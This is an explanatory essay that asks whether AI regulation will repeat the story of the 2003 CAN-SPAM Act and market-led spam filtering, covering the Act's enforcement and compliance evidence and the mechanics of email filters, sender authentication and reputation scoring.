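# Does AI regulation follow the pattern of the CAN-SPAM Act and the market-led fix of email spam filtering?

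## The 2003 spam law and the comparison with AI

The CAN-SPAM Act (Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing) is the United States federal law on commercial email, passed by Congress in late 2003 and in effect since 1 January 2004. More than twenty years later, nearly half of all email is still spam, roughly 160 billion messages a day. Most Gmail and Outlook users see only a small part of it, because the provider's software filters out the rest before they open their inbox. This history now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). If private software dealt with spam where a statute could not, the argument goes, private safety tools may do the same for AI.

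Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually sent to sell something or to defraud. A mailbox provider is a company that receives and stores email for its users. Older writing often calls it an "ISP" (internet service provider), because around 2003 the company that sold the internet connection, such as AOL, often ran the mailbox too. Laws on commercial email follow one of two basic rules. An opt-out rule lets a company email anyone until that person asks it to stop, while an opt-in rule lets it email only people who have already agreed.

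People disagreed about what counted as spam, which matters for judging the law. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the Congress that passed the Act, John McCain observed that some Americans wanted no unsolicited commercial email at all, while others liked getting offers. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises Congress, expected a dispute over whether the Act reduced spam. Supporters thought fraudulent email irritated people most. Opponents thought people objected to any unsolicited advertising, honest or not, and complained that the law made such advertising legitimate.

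### Why email invited spam

To deliver a message, one mail server connects to another, gives a sender's address and a recipient's address, and then sends the text. The protocol for this exchange, SMTP, dates from 1982. It originally gave the receiving server no way to confirm the sender's address, so a spammer could enter any address. Spammers could also send their mail through a stranger's badly configured server, known as an open relay, which hid where the mail came from and shifted part of the delivery load onto that server.

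The venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote in *It's Time to Put a Stop to Spam* (Above the Crowd, 2002) that sending one more email costs almost nothing. A CD with more than 10 million addresses sold for under $200, or about two thousandths of a cent per address. A firm that mails paper catalogues has to stop when the next catalogue costs more than it brings in, but a spammer rarely reaches that point. A spam campaign can therefore make a profit even if almost nobody buys.

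The burden fell on recipients instead. Gurley counted 151 pieces of spam in one corporate inbox between a Friday evening and the following Monday morning, and estimated losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to it. Economists call this kind of burden an externality because it falls on someone other than the party who causes it.

### From the Green Card message to Gmail

Unsolicited bulk messages are older than the public internet. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) recounts that in 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to over 400 users of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Spam became a public controversy in 1994, when two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement headed "Green Card Lottery – Final One?" to more than 5,500 boards on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Ferrara calls this the first mass email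 campaign, though strictly speaking it was not email. Rebecca Coyne, a public policy graduate, writes in *You Have 9,870 Unread Messages*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that angry readers sent so many complaints that the mail servers of the lawyers' provider crashed several times, and that one person wrote a program solely to find and delete the advertisement. After the backlash, Canter and Siegel wrote a book on how to get rich online.

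A year later the US government handed the internet backbone it had funded to private companies and lifted the ban on commercial use. Email advertising soon followed. Hayes (2003), in *Spam, Spam, Spam, Lovely Spam*, reported figures from a company that sold filters, which showed spam rising from 8 percent of email in 2001 to over 40 percent by the end of 2002.

By the time Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, 36 states already had laws against spam, and these differed a good deal. Many required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line. In 26 states, recipients had a private right of action, meaning they could sue spammers themselves. California and Delaware chose opt-in rules. CAN-SPAM preempted most of these state laws, replacing them with a single national opt-out rule.

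Companies were selling spam filters by 2002, and AOL blocked about 500 billion spam messages in 2003, before the Act took effect. Google launched Gmail, with a built-in spam filter, on 1 April 2004, three months after it did. The law and the filters developed over the same period, which makes it harder to say what effect each had on its own.

### What people expected

In his April 2002 column, Gurley argued for a law against spam. He rejected filters because of false positives, the harmless messages that a filter wrongly blocks. He thought a company would remove the software if it deleted one important sales enquiry. He compared relying on filters to making every business post armed guards against murder and theft, when it is cheaper to outlaw both and leave enforcement to the police. He also wanted ruthless prosecutions, with other countries joining in because spam crossed borders.

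The technology news site Techdirt answered him the same day in *The Government Needs To Save Us From Spam* (2002), pointing out that plenty of states already had spam laws but only a handful of people had managed to sue under them. Techdirt preferred to rely on "a technological solution that makes the returns from spam not worth it", though it welcomed any help a law could give. But enforcement was possible, at least for someone very patient. A reader in Washington State replied that about $7,500 had already been collected from spammers under that state's law and that around ten more cases were on the way to court.

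Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Stanford, proposed a law requiring unsolicited commercial email to carry the tag "[ADV:]" in its subject line. The first person to track down a sender who left it out would collect $10,000 from that sender. On 1 January 2003, Lessig promised to resign if such a law passed nationally and did not substantially reduce spam, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Label/Bounty Spam Legislation* (2003). The journalist Declan McCullagh, whom Lessig had asked to judge the bet, expected the law to fail. CAN-SPAM did not require the tag and paid no bounties, so the most specific forecast of the period was never tested.

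Other writers leaned towards law more generally. Udell (2003), in *James Gleick on spam*, described the science writer James Gleick as more hopeful about laws than about filters, and agreed with him. Christopher Caldwell of *The Weekly Standard* thought keeping the internet usable would require "an entire range of federal regulations".

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, replied to Caldwell. The institute's fullest forecast, though, is in testimony that its witness gave while the 2003 bills were pending. The witness traced spam to the lack of any check on who the sender was and the spammer's ability to push costs onto recipients, and argued that labels and do-not-spam lists would address neither. The witness expected the worst spammers to ignore a statute or move abroad, leaving small honest businesses with the paperwork. The testimony argued that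 industry would have to solve the problem by authenticating senders, limiting how much one account could send, using "challenge-and-response" mailboxes that make a stranger answer a query before a message gets through, and eventually charging some form of postage. The witness also worried that marketers who complied with a federal law would claim a right to have their mail delivered, and argued that providers had to stay free to block mail ruthlessly.

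Bill Gates took a middle position. In a June 2003 open letter, which Internet News' *Gates* (2003) reported, he backed better technology, more lawsuits and federal legislation, but called self-regulation the most effective remedy.

The sceptics about law come out of this better than the others. They were right to expect a technical solution, but partly wrong about which one. Gurley was wrong that false positives would make filters unworkable, partly because providers learned to put suspect mail in a separate folder, where a mistake can be undone. Cato's witness was right that many spammers would ignore the statute and that authentication would come. Email postage was never adopted, though Gates proposed it in 2004. In 2023 the technology journalist Jon Stokes, in Blaze Media's *AI will make spam worse, but banning it is disastrous*, still blamed the persistence of spam on senders not having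 to pay. Challenge-and-response mailboxes did not become the norm either. Most inboxes were cleared by filters that judge a message by its content and its sender's record. Cato's witness said little about that approach, apart from praising shared lists of known spammers.

### The argument about AI

Put as an argument, the comparison with AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law failed. CAN-SPAM did little to reduce spam.
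2. Private filters succeeded. Mailbox providers, working to keep their customers, removed most spam from view.
3. AI resembles spam in the ways that explain why the law failed and the filters succeeded.
4. So private tools will do most of the work of preventing harm from AI, and legislation will do little.

The tools are mainly AI safety filters, which are programs that check an AI model's inputs or outputs, or an AI agent's actions, and block what they classify as harmful.

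Jim Harper made the spam half of this argument in *CAN-SPAM Didn't*, a November 2006 post for the Cato Institute. He called the regulation a failure, with three in four emails still spam, and credited commercial providers and their filters for the improvement in people's inboxes. He wanted Congress to "abandon the enterprise entirely". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) provides better evidence that filters made the difference, because it enforces the Act and had no motive to disparage it. The FTC told Congress in December 2005 that spam had begun to decline, but conceded that blocking and filtering might deserve more of the credit than the Act, according to Mark (2005) in *FTC*.

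The claims that the CAN-SPAM Act failed and that spam filtering succeeded both need qualification. Whether the Act failed depends on what people expected of it. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, had warned that legislation would be no "silver bullet", and Seltzer (2008), in *5 Years After CAN-SPAM*, recalled that nobody thought the Act would solve the problem and judged that it had helped marginally. Filters have changed how much spam people see much more than how much spammers send. Ferrara describes the large providers' detection systems as nearly perfect, while Slawson (2024), in *Political Spam*, describes the same providers as stuck in a "cat-and-mouse game" they are unlikely ever to win. Both can be right if success means catching almost all spam now but having to do so again as spammers adapt.

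The argument depends most on the third premise, which people spell out least. Three features of spam seem to have mattered. Sending it was cheap enough to repeat without limit. Offenders could hide or move abroad, so the law mostly reached people already inclined to obey it. And the mailbox provider stood between the spammer and the victim, could see the traffic, and would lose customers if it let too much spam through. The first two features have fairly obvious counterparts in AI. The third is more doubtful, because the victim of spam was the mailbox provider's own customer, whereas a person harmed through the misuse of an AI model may have no dealings with the company that runs it.

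David Booth, writing on a web standards mailing list in February 2023, noted that one spam message getting past a filter is a minor annoyance, while one successful AI-written propaganda or targeted phishing campaign could have grave consequences. (Phishing messages pretend to come from someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money.) A filter that misses one message in a thousand is excellent against spam but may be useless against such campaigns.

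Different people have published parts of this argument, but those who come closest to making all of it stop short of its conclusion, so it is fairest not to attribute the whole argument to anyone. The closest text is AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that defences against misuse have to sit mainly outside the AI model, because the model lacks the context. An email about an urgent deadline, for example, may be ordinary office mail or phishing, depending on where its link leads. They write that the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of bad web addresses, which have "gradually gotten pretty good". This appeals to the history of spam filtering, but those defences work at the recipient's end, while an AI developer's own filter works at the sender's. Narayanan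 and Kapoor also do not say that law failed or that private tools are enough, and they want a rule requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting software flaws contained computer worms without restrictions on computers. Yet they say that government must legislate and pay for defences of this kind. Jon Askonas and Samuel Hammond, whom Stokes quotes, expected defenders to stay ahead of AI-written spam and warned that regulation could slow them down. In the same passage, they called for regulation to keep powerful models from becoming open-weight, meaning published so that anyone can run them without the developer's filters.

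Others draw different lessons from the spam years. Coyne, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (2026), argues that the law was weak by design, so we can learn little from its failure about what a stronger law could have done. Another objection is that filtering, even if it worked, left a few large mailbox providers deciding whose mail arrives. Ferrara argues that regulation alone was ineffective because spammers could move to more permissive countries, but that combining it with technical measures brought significant progress. Congress had taken much the same view in the Act itself, finding that federal legislation alone could not solve the problem of spam and that new technology and cooperation with other countries would also be necessary (U.S. Code, 2022).

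## What the CAN-SPAM Act required and what it changed

The argument about AI starts from the claim that the CAN-SPAM Act failed. Testing that claim means separating four outcomes that are often confused: how much spam people send, how much of it reaches inboxes, whether lawful marketers obey the Act, and whether spammers obey it. These outcomes diverged after 2004, so defenders and critics of the Act have often both had accurate figures.

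### The duties

The Act covers commercial email, meaning messages whose main purpose is to advertise. It allows such messages, even to strangers, on six basic conditions:

- The header, which is the routing information attached to a message, must be accurate. A sender may not give a false address or disguise the mail as coming from someone else's computer.
- The subject line must not mislead people about the contents.
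- The message must make clear that it is an advertisement, unless the recipient has agreed to receive it.
- It must give the sender's postal address.
- It must explain how to opt out, and the link or reply address for doing so must work for at least 30 days after the message goes out.
- After an opt-out, the sender has ten business days to stop, and may not sell or pass on that person's address.

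Sexually explicit advertising must also carry a warning label in the subject line and keep explicit material out of the part of the message people see first. A sender whose message breaks one of the main rules may face higher damages for also using certain practices, such as "harvesting" addresses from websites with software or "dictionary attacks", in which a program guesses addresses by trying combinations of letters.

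These duties fall on whoever "initiates" a message, which the Act defines to include anyone who pays for it. The definition matters because many spammers worked on commission, which let the merchants they advertised for claim to know nothing about the emails. A separate section covers merchants who profit from spam with forged headers. It requires proof that the merchant knew or should have known about the forgery, and the FTC never used it in the Act's first two years.

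### Who could enforce them, and how

The fullest account of early enforcement is the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), which Congress ordered when it passed the law. At that time the FTC could seek up to $11,000 per violation. State attorneys general could claim damages of up to $250 per violation and internet providers up to $100, and a court could triple either sum for the aggravating practices. A single spam campaign can involve millions of violations, so the theoretical totals were enormous. The FTC saw little point in tripling damages, since most such defendants could not have paid the original sum.

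The Act also created five crimes, all involving hijacking or deception: breaking into computers to send spam, relaying it through other people's servers to deceive, forging headers, registering accounts or domain names with false details, and falsely claiming to own blocks of internet addresses. The maximum sentence is five years if the spam furthered another felony or the offender has an earlier conviction of this kind. Otherwise it is one or three years, depending on the offence.

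The FTC, the Department of Justice, several other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can bring cases under the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot. Many recipients had been able to sue under the state laws that the Act mostly displaced. In 2009 a federal appeals court confirmed that the Act's private right to sue was narrow when it upheld the dismissal of a private plaintiff's suit for lack of standing.

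By December 2005, the enforcers had brought more than 50 cases. The FTC brought 20 of them, against 64 known defendants. The Department of Justice had brought four criminal prosecutions and won guilty pleas in each. A former AOL employee who stole a database of customers' screen names for a spammer got 15 months in prison, and a man who used an internet provider's computers without permission to advertise timeshares got 12 months. Internet providers had sued more than 100 named people and companies and more than 580 unidentified ones.

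Spammers were hard to identify, as those 580 unnamed defendants show. Forged headers and hijacked computers hid the sender, and the FTC had no power to make a foreign company reveal who had registered a website. It asked Congress for help with cross-border investigations and received it in 2006. Collecting the money was also hard. One American defendant had sent spam from computers around the world, given a Swedish contact address and forwarded the proceeds to Latvia. He settled for $485,000, and the court suspended a judgment of $5.9 million.

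### What lawful marketers did

The FTC told Congress that the Act was effective, but it used an unusual definition. It counted a provision as effective if legitimate senders had adopted it as good practice or if it made cases against spammers easier to bring. It refused to judge the Act by the amount of spam, arguing that this depended mostly on filters and spammers' changing tactics. That argument about cause and effect is reasonable, but under the FTC's definition a provision could count as effective even if spam doubled.

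The Act did well on the first of these tests. In 2005, FTC staff signed up for email from 100 leading online merchants and later asked them to stop. The table shows the merchants' compliance alongside the charges in the FTC's first 20 cases against spammers.

| Duty | Compliance by leading merchants | FTC cases alleging a breach (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate header | not measured | 12 |
| Honest subject line | nearly 100% | 8 |
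| Clear that it is an advertisement | 97% | 3 |
| Postal address | 94% | 18 |
| Opt-out notice and working mechanism | 100% | 15 |
| Stopping after an opt-out | 89% | 2 |

Even with 89 percent complying, about one in nine of the country's best-known online shops kept emailing people who had told them to stop. But a larger survey by Arial Software, an email marketing company, found that under 2 percent of more than 1,000 merchants ignored such requests.

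It is less clear how much of this good behaviour the Act caused. A survey by EmailLabs, another marketing firm, found 95 percent compliance with the opt-out rules in January 2004, the month the Act took effect. Most large merchants are unlikely to have built their opt-out systems in a few weeks, and the FTC described the opt-out rules as turning existing good practice into law.

The requirement to include a postal address is the part of the Act most likely to have changed what marketers did, since they have little commercial reason to print a street address at the bottom of an email. EmailLabs found one in 56 percent of messages in January 2004, the research firm JupiterResearch found that 64 percent of leading marketers complied that April, and the FTC found an address in 94 percent of messages in 2005. The surveys used different methods, and the first may have included receipts and other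 messages that did not need an address, so the rise was probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The FTC also did not check whether the addresses were real. Still, large companies seem to have started including addresses because the law required it.

### What spammers did

Compliance among spammers was very low. MX Logic, a company that sold email filtering, reviewed 10,000 randomly selected messages a week for a postal address, an opt-out mechanism, an honest subject line and, where relevant, the adult label. According to the FTC, the monthly share that met all the conditions ranged from 0.54 percent in January 2004 to 7 percent that December, and averaged about 3 percent.

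*CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) summarises a smaller study by Grimes, who checked individual messages for compliance. Of 1,133 advertisements that five email accounts received in June 2004, 14.3 percent had a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. In a second sample of 801 from autumn 2006, 5.7 percent did. Online pharmacies were the largest group of advertisers in the study, and one of their 179 messages in the first sample complied.

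Grimes's test was stricter than the law on subject lines. It failed any message whose subject line did not reveal the product, whereas the Act forbids only deceptive subject lines. Grimes also left out phishing and other obvious scams, which made the test more lenient. The second sample came from two accounts rather than five, which weakens the comparison between the years. But the low figures do not depend on the subject lines. Grimes also tried the opt-out links, and the share of advertisements with a working link fell from 35.5 percent to 11.5 percent.

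Kigerl wrote a program to check 2,071,965 spam messages from February 1998 to December 2008 for signs of compliance with the Act. The messages came from a public archive of mail sent to bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam. Kigerl compared the program's results on 50 messages with those of a human reader using Cohen's kappa, a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

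The opt-out check, which searched for phrases such as "unsubscribe", scored 0.9. The address check scored 0.73, although its pattern required a compass direction such as "NE" and would have missed "12 Main Street". The subject-line check, which passed any message that repeated one significant word from the subject in the body, scored only 0.29. A check for advertising labels scored 0.16, and Kigerl dropped it.

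With these tools, Kigerl found no significant change in opt-outs or postal addresses after the Act took effect. The share of honest subject lines fell by about nine percentage points, from 81 percent. This result is the least reliable because it depends on the weakest of the three remaining checks, and the decline had begun in early 2002, well before the Act.

Another problem with all such counts is that some apparent compliance was fake. Brightmail, another filtering company, reported in February 2004 that spammers had for years been adding invented addresses and useless opt-out links to get past simple filters. A program that searches for the word "unsubscribe" counts these messages as compliant, so the true rate was probably lower than the measured one. Spammers had good reason not to comply, since an honest subject line makes a message easy to filter and a real address makes its sender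 easy to find.

### How much spam people sent

Estimates of spam come from firms that each handle only part of the world's email, and for the first two years after the Act they are ambiguous. Figures from the security company MessageLabs showed spam at 63 percent of email in late December 2003, rising until July 2004 and then falling to 65 percent by July 2005. MX Logic reported 67 percent for the first eight months of 2005, a nine percent decrease from the year before. The FTC relied on figures like these when it said that spam had begun to decline, but any decline did not last. Kigerl cites a Microsoft report that put spam at 97 percent of all email in 2009. These percentages are an imperfect measure of spam because they also change when the amount of ordinary email changes.

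Kigerl used the bait-address archive to test the Act's effect on volume more formally, with an interrupted time series. This method models how a quantity usually changes from month to month, then checks for a departure from that pattern at a chosen date, here January 2004. Kigerl analysed monthly changes in the logarithm of the spam count. In an ordinary month the logarithm rose by 0.069, equivalent to a rise of about 7 percent in the count. The estimated effect of the Act was −0.132, equivalent to a one-off drop of about 12 percent. But the standard error was 0.335, so a drop of that size could easily have been chance (p = 0.69).

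Kigerl correctly concluded that the Act had no observable impact on the amount of spam, but this does not show that it had no impact. The standard error is so large that the 95 percent confidence interval stretches from a fall of about 55 percent to a rise of about 69 percent. Kigerl also tested for a sudden shift in the month the Act took effect, but a law like this would probably work slowly, as cases reached the courts and other spammers heard about them.

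The data come from bait addresses, which nobody uses to buy anything, agree to receive advertising or opt out. They therefore show what indiscriminate spammers do and very little about lawful marketers. The count also depends on how the owner runs the archive. There was a huge spike between August and October 2006 because the owner had started accepting mail to misspelt addresses. Kigerl compared the monthly counts with the FTC's collection of nearly 480 million emails and found a strong correlation of 0.81, but two series that both rise for years tend to correlate anyway.

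A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison country. Spam was growing quickly along with the internet, so the study cannot show how fast it would have grown without the Act. Kigerl raised a similar objection, suggesting that the years before 2004 may have been too early in the history of spam to be a fair baseline.

A later study, Kigerl's (2014) doctoral dissertation *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act*, addressed one of these problems by measuring the law's enforcement instead of its mere existence. Kigerl collected 5,490,905 spam messages from March 1998 to November 2013 and derived 17 measures of spammers' behaviour from them. Kigerl then compared these with 11 measures of enforcement, public opinion and attention to the Act, controlling for economic and technological trends.

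The results, which Kigerl (2015) reported in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, were more favourable to the law. Months with more trials and convictions of spammers were followed by months with less spam. Spam was also lower when spammers spent more days in detention in total. Fines made no difference. Spam was higher, however, when there were more news articles about spammers in detention. Kigerl suggested that because most detentions were short, reading about them may have taught other spammers that the punishment was trivial.

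These are correlations, and comparing 17 measures with 11 others gives 187 possible pairings, so a few should look significant by chance. Causation could also run the other way, since journalists may write more about arrested spammers when spam is getting worse. The finding on fines is easier to believe because it fits what happened in the courts, though Kigerl and the FTC explain it differently. Kigerl thought many spammers were rich enough to treat a fine as a business cost, while the FTC kept meeting defendants who could not pay, and a fine does little to deter either group.

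Meanwhile, spam was shifting toward phishing, which the Act does not cover. An industry group counted 176 distinct phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005. A message that only tries to steal a password is not commercial email as the Act defines it, so even perfect compliance would not have stopped some of the most harmful spam. The FTC saw no need to extend the Act to phishing, since it could already prosecute phishing under older laws against deception.

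### How much spam reached people

Inboxes did improve. AOL said that its members received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003. The Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group, found that the share of email users annoyed by spam fell from 77 percent in February 2004 to 67 percent in January 2005. However, AOL had a commercial interest in reporting less spam, and Pew suggested that the drop it found could partly reflect people getting used to spam.

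The FTC had evidence for the credit it gave to filtering. In its own test, the filters of two free email services stopped most spam. In the press release for its 2005 report, the FTC also said that "rigorous law enforcement has had a deterrent effect on spammers", but the report contains little evidence for this. The strongest is a remark by MX Logic that better filters and well-publicised prosecutions "might be having some effect", which does not separate the effect of one from the other.

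### Two stronger measures the FTC rejected

When Congress passed the Act, it left two stronger measures for the FTC to consider. The first was a national do-not-email registry, modeled on the do-not-call registry for telemarketing. Six months after that registry opened, 92 percent of the people who had joined reported fewer calls.

The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against copying the Do Not Call registry for email. Phone numbers are easy to find or guess because they have a fixed length and telemarketers can dial them in sequence. Working email addresses are harder to find because no directory lists them and the possible combinations are almost endless. A spammer who guesses will send a lot of undeliverable mail, which alerts the provider's filters. A government list of live addresses would solve that problem for the spammer, and the FTC warned that it could become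 a "National Do Spam Registry". Verified addresses reportedly sold for as much as 50 cents each, and the FTC calculated that even at one cent each, a registry of 300 million would be worth $3 million.

Keeping the list secret would not have protected the addresses on it. In the version most bidders proposed, a marketer would send its mailing list to the government and get it back with the registered addresses removed. The marketer could then compare the two lists and learn that every missing address was live. Some bidders suggested storing each address as a hash, a scrambled code that can't practically be turned back into the original, but a spammer could hash guessed addresses with the same method and look for matches. Registering whole domains, such as everything ending in "@ftc.gov", would have avoided the leak because domain names are public, but the FTC still could not have identified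 a spammer who ignored the list.

For this reason the FTC wanted sender authentication first, meaning technical checks that a message comes from the domain it names. The FTC said it could begin a process that might end in a compulsory standard if the industry failed to agree on one. So at least in this case, the regulator saw technology as a support for the law rather than an alternative to it, because it thought the law would remain weak until technology made senders identifiable.

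The second measure was a national version of the states' "ADV" label. The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) found that such laws had a poor record. Twenty states had passed one, but only California had won a case that included labelling violations. In an FTC sample from 2003, 2 percent of messages carried the label, although only five of the state laws were in force by then. Japan introduced a label in 2002, but spam did not appear to decrease. South Korea introduced one in 2001 and found spammers writing "A*D*V*" to evade filters. It banned such alterations, then also required an "@" sign when spam still did not fall.

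The FTC's main objection was that labels would penalise honest companies. Filters would remove their labelled mail, while fraudulent spam would arrive without a label. Several consumer groups still wanted labels, arguing that people could at least sort the lawful advertising, and one of the five commissioners dissented. But CAUCE, which campaigned against spam and so had good reason to want effective laws, endorsed the FTC's conclusion. The objection is convincing against a label on its own, but it applies less well to Lawrence Lessig's proposal, which added a bounty for tracking down senders who left the label out.

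### Whether opt-in laws did better

Critics of the CAN-SPAM Act often say that Congress was wrong to choose an opt-out rule. The FTC noted that most European countries had opt-in rules for email to consumers. Britain's rules took effect in December 2003, Australia's opt-in law was fully in force by April 2004, and Canada's took effect in July 2014.

An opt-in rule has the advantage of not relying on people to answer spam. In a survey from October 2003, 83 percent of adult computer users said they would delete or ignore unsolicited email from a stranger, and only 4 percent said they would try to unsubscribe. Many believed that replying would confirm their address and bring more spam. The FTC had tested this in 2002 and found that replying did not bring more spam, but it also found that most of the opt-out links it tried did not work.

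An opt-in rule, however, adds little against fraudulent spam. A spammer who forges headers is already breaking the American law, and making the message illegal for a second reason does not help anyone find the sender. Either rule is also hard to enforce across national borders. In April 2004 the FTC sued a group in Australia that was sending Americans spam with unsupported diet and health claims. It won a default judgment that included $2.2 million for consumers, but it needed an Australian agency to supply information and help serve the papers. That cooperation helped the case more than the choice between opt-in and opt-out could have.

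The FTC's report also cites studies finding that people in Finland and Canada, like people in the United States, were receiving less spam and finding it less annoying. Finland had an opt-in rule, the United States had an opt-out rule, and Canada would not have a spam law in force for another nine years. If the type of law had been the main influence, the results would probably have differed between these countries, so better filtering is a more likely explanation for the shared improvement. However, a comparison of three countries over a short period cannot rule out a smaller effect from opt-in laws, and figures on what people received are weak evidence of what senders in each country sent.

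An opt-in law should most clearly affect companies that want to obey the law. Kigerl, who recommended the rule for the United States, expected it at least to reduce the annoyance from legitimate marketers. Even this depends on companies taking the law seriously. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the UK broke an existing requirement to be clearly identifiable, including email from organisations that considered themselves law-abiding.

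American marketers, meanwhile, faced something close to an opt-in rule from private companies. According to the FTC, internet providers generally banned unsolicited bulk email in their terms of use, and AOL reserved its list of approved bulk senders for those who emailed only people who had given permission. A company could therefore comply with the CAN-SPAM Act and still fail to reach AOL's customers. This narrowed the practical gap between the American law and stricter laws abroad, at least for large senders.

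### How far "little effect" is right

On the best reading of the evidence, the Act had little effect on the amount of spam, though Kigerl's first study was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. It had more effect on companies. Large merchants followed nearly all of the rules, and the spread of postal addresses in commercial email suggests that the law caused some of this compliance. The Act also gave prosecutors charges that were easier to prove, and Kigerl's later results suggest that using them more often, with longer sentences, might have reduced spam. Nobody seriously tried this, and the FTC brought only 20 cases in two years against an industry sending billions of messages. The history is therefore better evidence about a mild, lightly enforced law than about what law can do in general.

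The Act influenced identifiable companies with reputations to protect, but had little effect on people who could hide. This difference matters most for the comparison with AI, because the companies that develop the most capable models are as easy to find as any large retailer, while many of the people who might misuse those models are as hard to find as spammers. The Act's failure is therefore a reason to doubt laws aimed at anonymous misusers, but it is much weaker evidence about laws aimed at AI developers.

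## How spam filters work and how much they stop

Enforcing the CAN-SPAM Act requires finding the spammer, but a filter can sort messages without anyone knowing who sent them. Filters could therefore work against the anonymous senders whom the Act barely affected.

Large mailbox providers run several checks, starting with those that need the least computing. In 2005 the FTC ordered nine providers, which together held over 60 percent of the market for consumer email accounts, to explain how they did this. Google engineers described Gmail's version in two papers over the next two years. The basic design has lasted, though the details have changed. Google's current guide, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists the sender's internet address and domain, authentication, and user feedback among the signals Gmail uses.

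### The path of a message

Suppose a spammer advertises pills to a Gmail user in a message disguised as mail from a well-known shop. The spammer sends it from a "zombie", a home computer hijacked without its owner's knowledge. In the mid-2000s, estimates of the share of spam sent from zombies ranged from 48 to 80 percent.

A zombie's internet provider can try to stop the message before it leaves the provider's network. Mail servers normally reach each other through a channel called port 25, and many providers block home computers from using it directly. The zombie then has to send through the provider's own mail server, which limits how many messages each customer can send. One provider told the FTC that these two measures had cut zombie spam from its network to almost nothing in 2004. But the world had thousands of internet providers, and spammers could use zombies on any network without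 these measures.

If the message gets out, the zombie connects to one of Gmail's servers. Before the server receives any text, it has the zombie's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. It can look this number up in a blocklist, a shared list of addresses known to send spam, and refuse the connection if the number is listed. This uses very little bandwidth or computing power because the server doesn't receive or analyse the message. Some providers told the FTC that they turned away more than 80 percent of incoming email at this point.

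Public blocklists did less well on their own. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) cited a study in which two or more lists together identified only half of spam. Large providers probably did better because they could add their own records of which machines had sent spam to their users. Newly infected computers are also hard for any list to catch, and there were many of them. The FTC's *Spam Summit* (2007) quoted a filtering company's estimate that over a million IP addresses took part in spam and virus attacks each day. Blocking an IP address can also hurt innocent senders, since several organisations may share it.

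Providers have gentler options for machines they know little about. In greylisting, which Ferrara describes, the server rejects a doubtful machine's first attempt to deliver to a particular person, records the attempt, and accepts the message if the machine tries again. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, but spammers rarely did. Providers can also limit how many messages an unknown machine can deliver per day.

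If the zombie passes these checks, the server uses sender authentication, which now has three main standards, to test whether the message really comes from the shop. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the shop publishes a list of the IP addresses that send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on it. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the shop's server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature with the shop's published public key. DMARC, a later addition, checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches the one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. It also lets the shop tell other companies what to do with messages that fail.

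The pill advertisement fails these checks if the shop has set them up. But the spammer could register a new domain, follow all three standards correctly and send spam under that name. Singaraju and Kang noted that spammers were among the early adopters of authentication. A sender who passes the checks may therefore still be dishonest, but authentication makes the sender's name hard to forge, so the provider can keep a record of what people using that name have sent.

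### Sender reputation

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, explained how Google kept this record. Each authenticated domain had a score from 0 (it sent only spam) to 100 (it sent none). Google calculated the score from how Gmail had classified the domain's earlier messages and how often users had marked its mail as spam or not spam. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, a programmer's summary of the paper, gave 5 and 80 as example cut-offs. With those, Gmail would treat all mail from a domain below 5 as spam, deliver all mail from a domain above 80, and pass the rest to a filter that examined the message itself.

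Most domains scored near the top or bottom of the scale. Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, quoted some of the results in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (2007). eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to deliver its mail automatically. Many of the messages from domains in the middle came from legitimate bulk senders with poor mailing practices.

Reputation scores depend on authentication, because spammers who could forge eBay's name would benefit from eBay's score, and users' complaints about the spam would lower it. According to Metro, Google could authenticate about 74 percent of wanted mail but only about 40 percent of spam. These figures include messages from domains that had not published an SPF list, where Google guessed from the IP address whether the message was genuine.

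A reputation system also has to decide how much weight to give the past. RepuScore, which Singaraju and Kang designed so that organisations could share their records, shows the trade-off clearly. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and at the end of each period it updates them roughly like this:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × (good messages ÷ all messages)

The good and total messages are those from the latest period, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the old score counts. Suppose a company has a score of 0.95 when a spammer takes over its mail server and sends nothing but spam. If α is 0.8, the score is still 0.76 after one period and 0.61 after two, so a lot of spam may get through. If α is 0.2, the score drops to 0.19 after one period, but an honest company could then lose its good score because of one unpopular newsletter.

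New domains are also a problem because they have no sending history. A low starting score prevents honest newcomers from getting their mail delivered, while a high one lets a spammer use a domain until its score falls and then register another.

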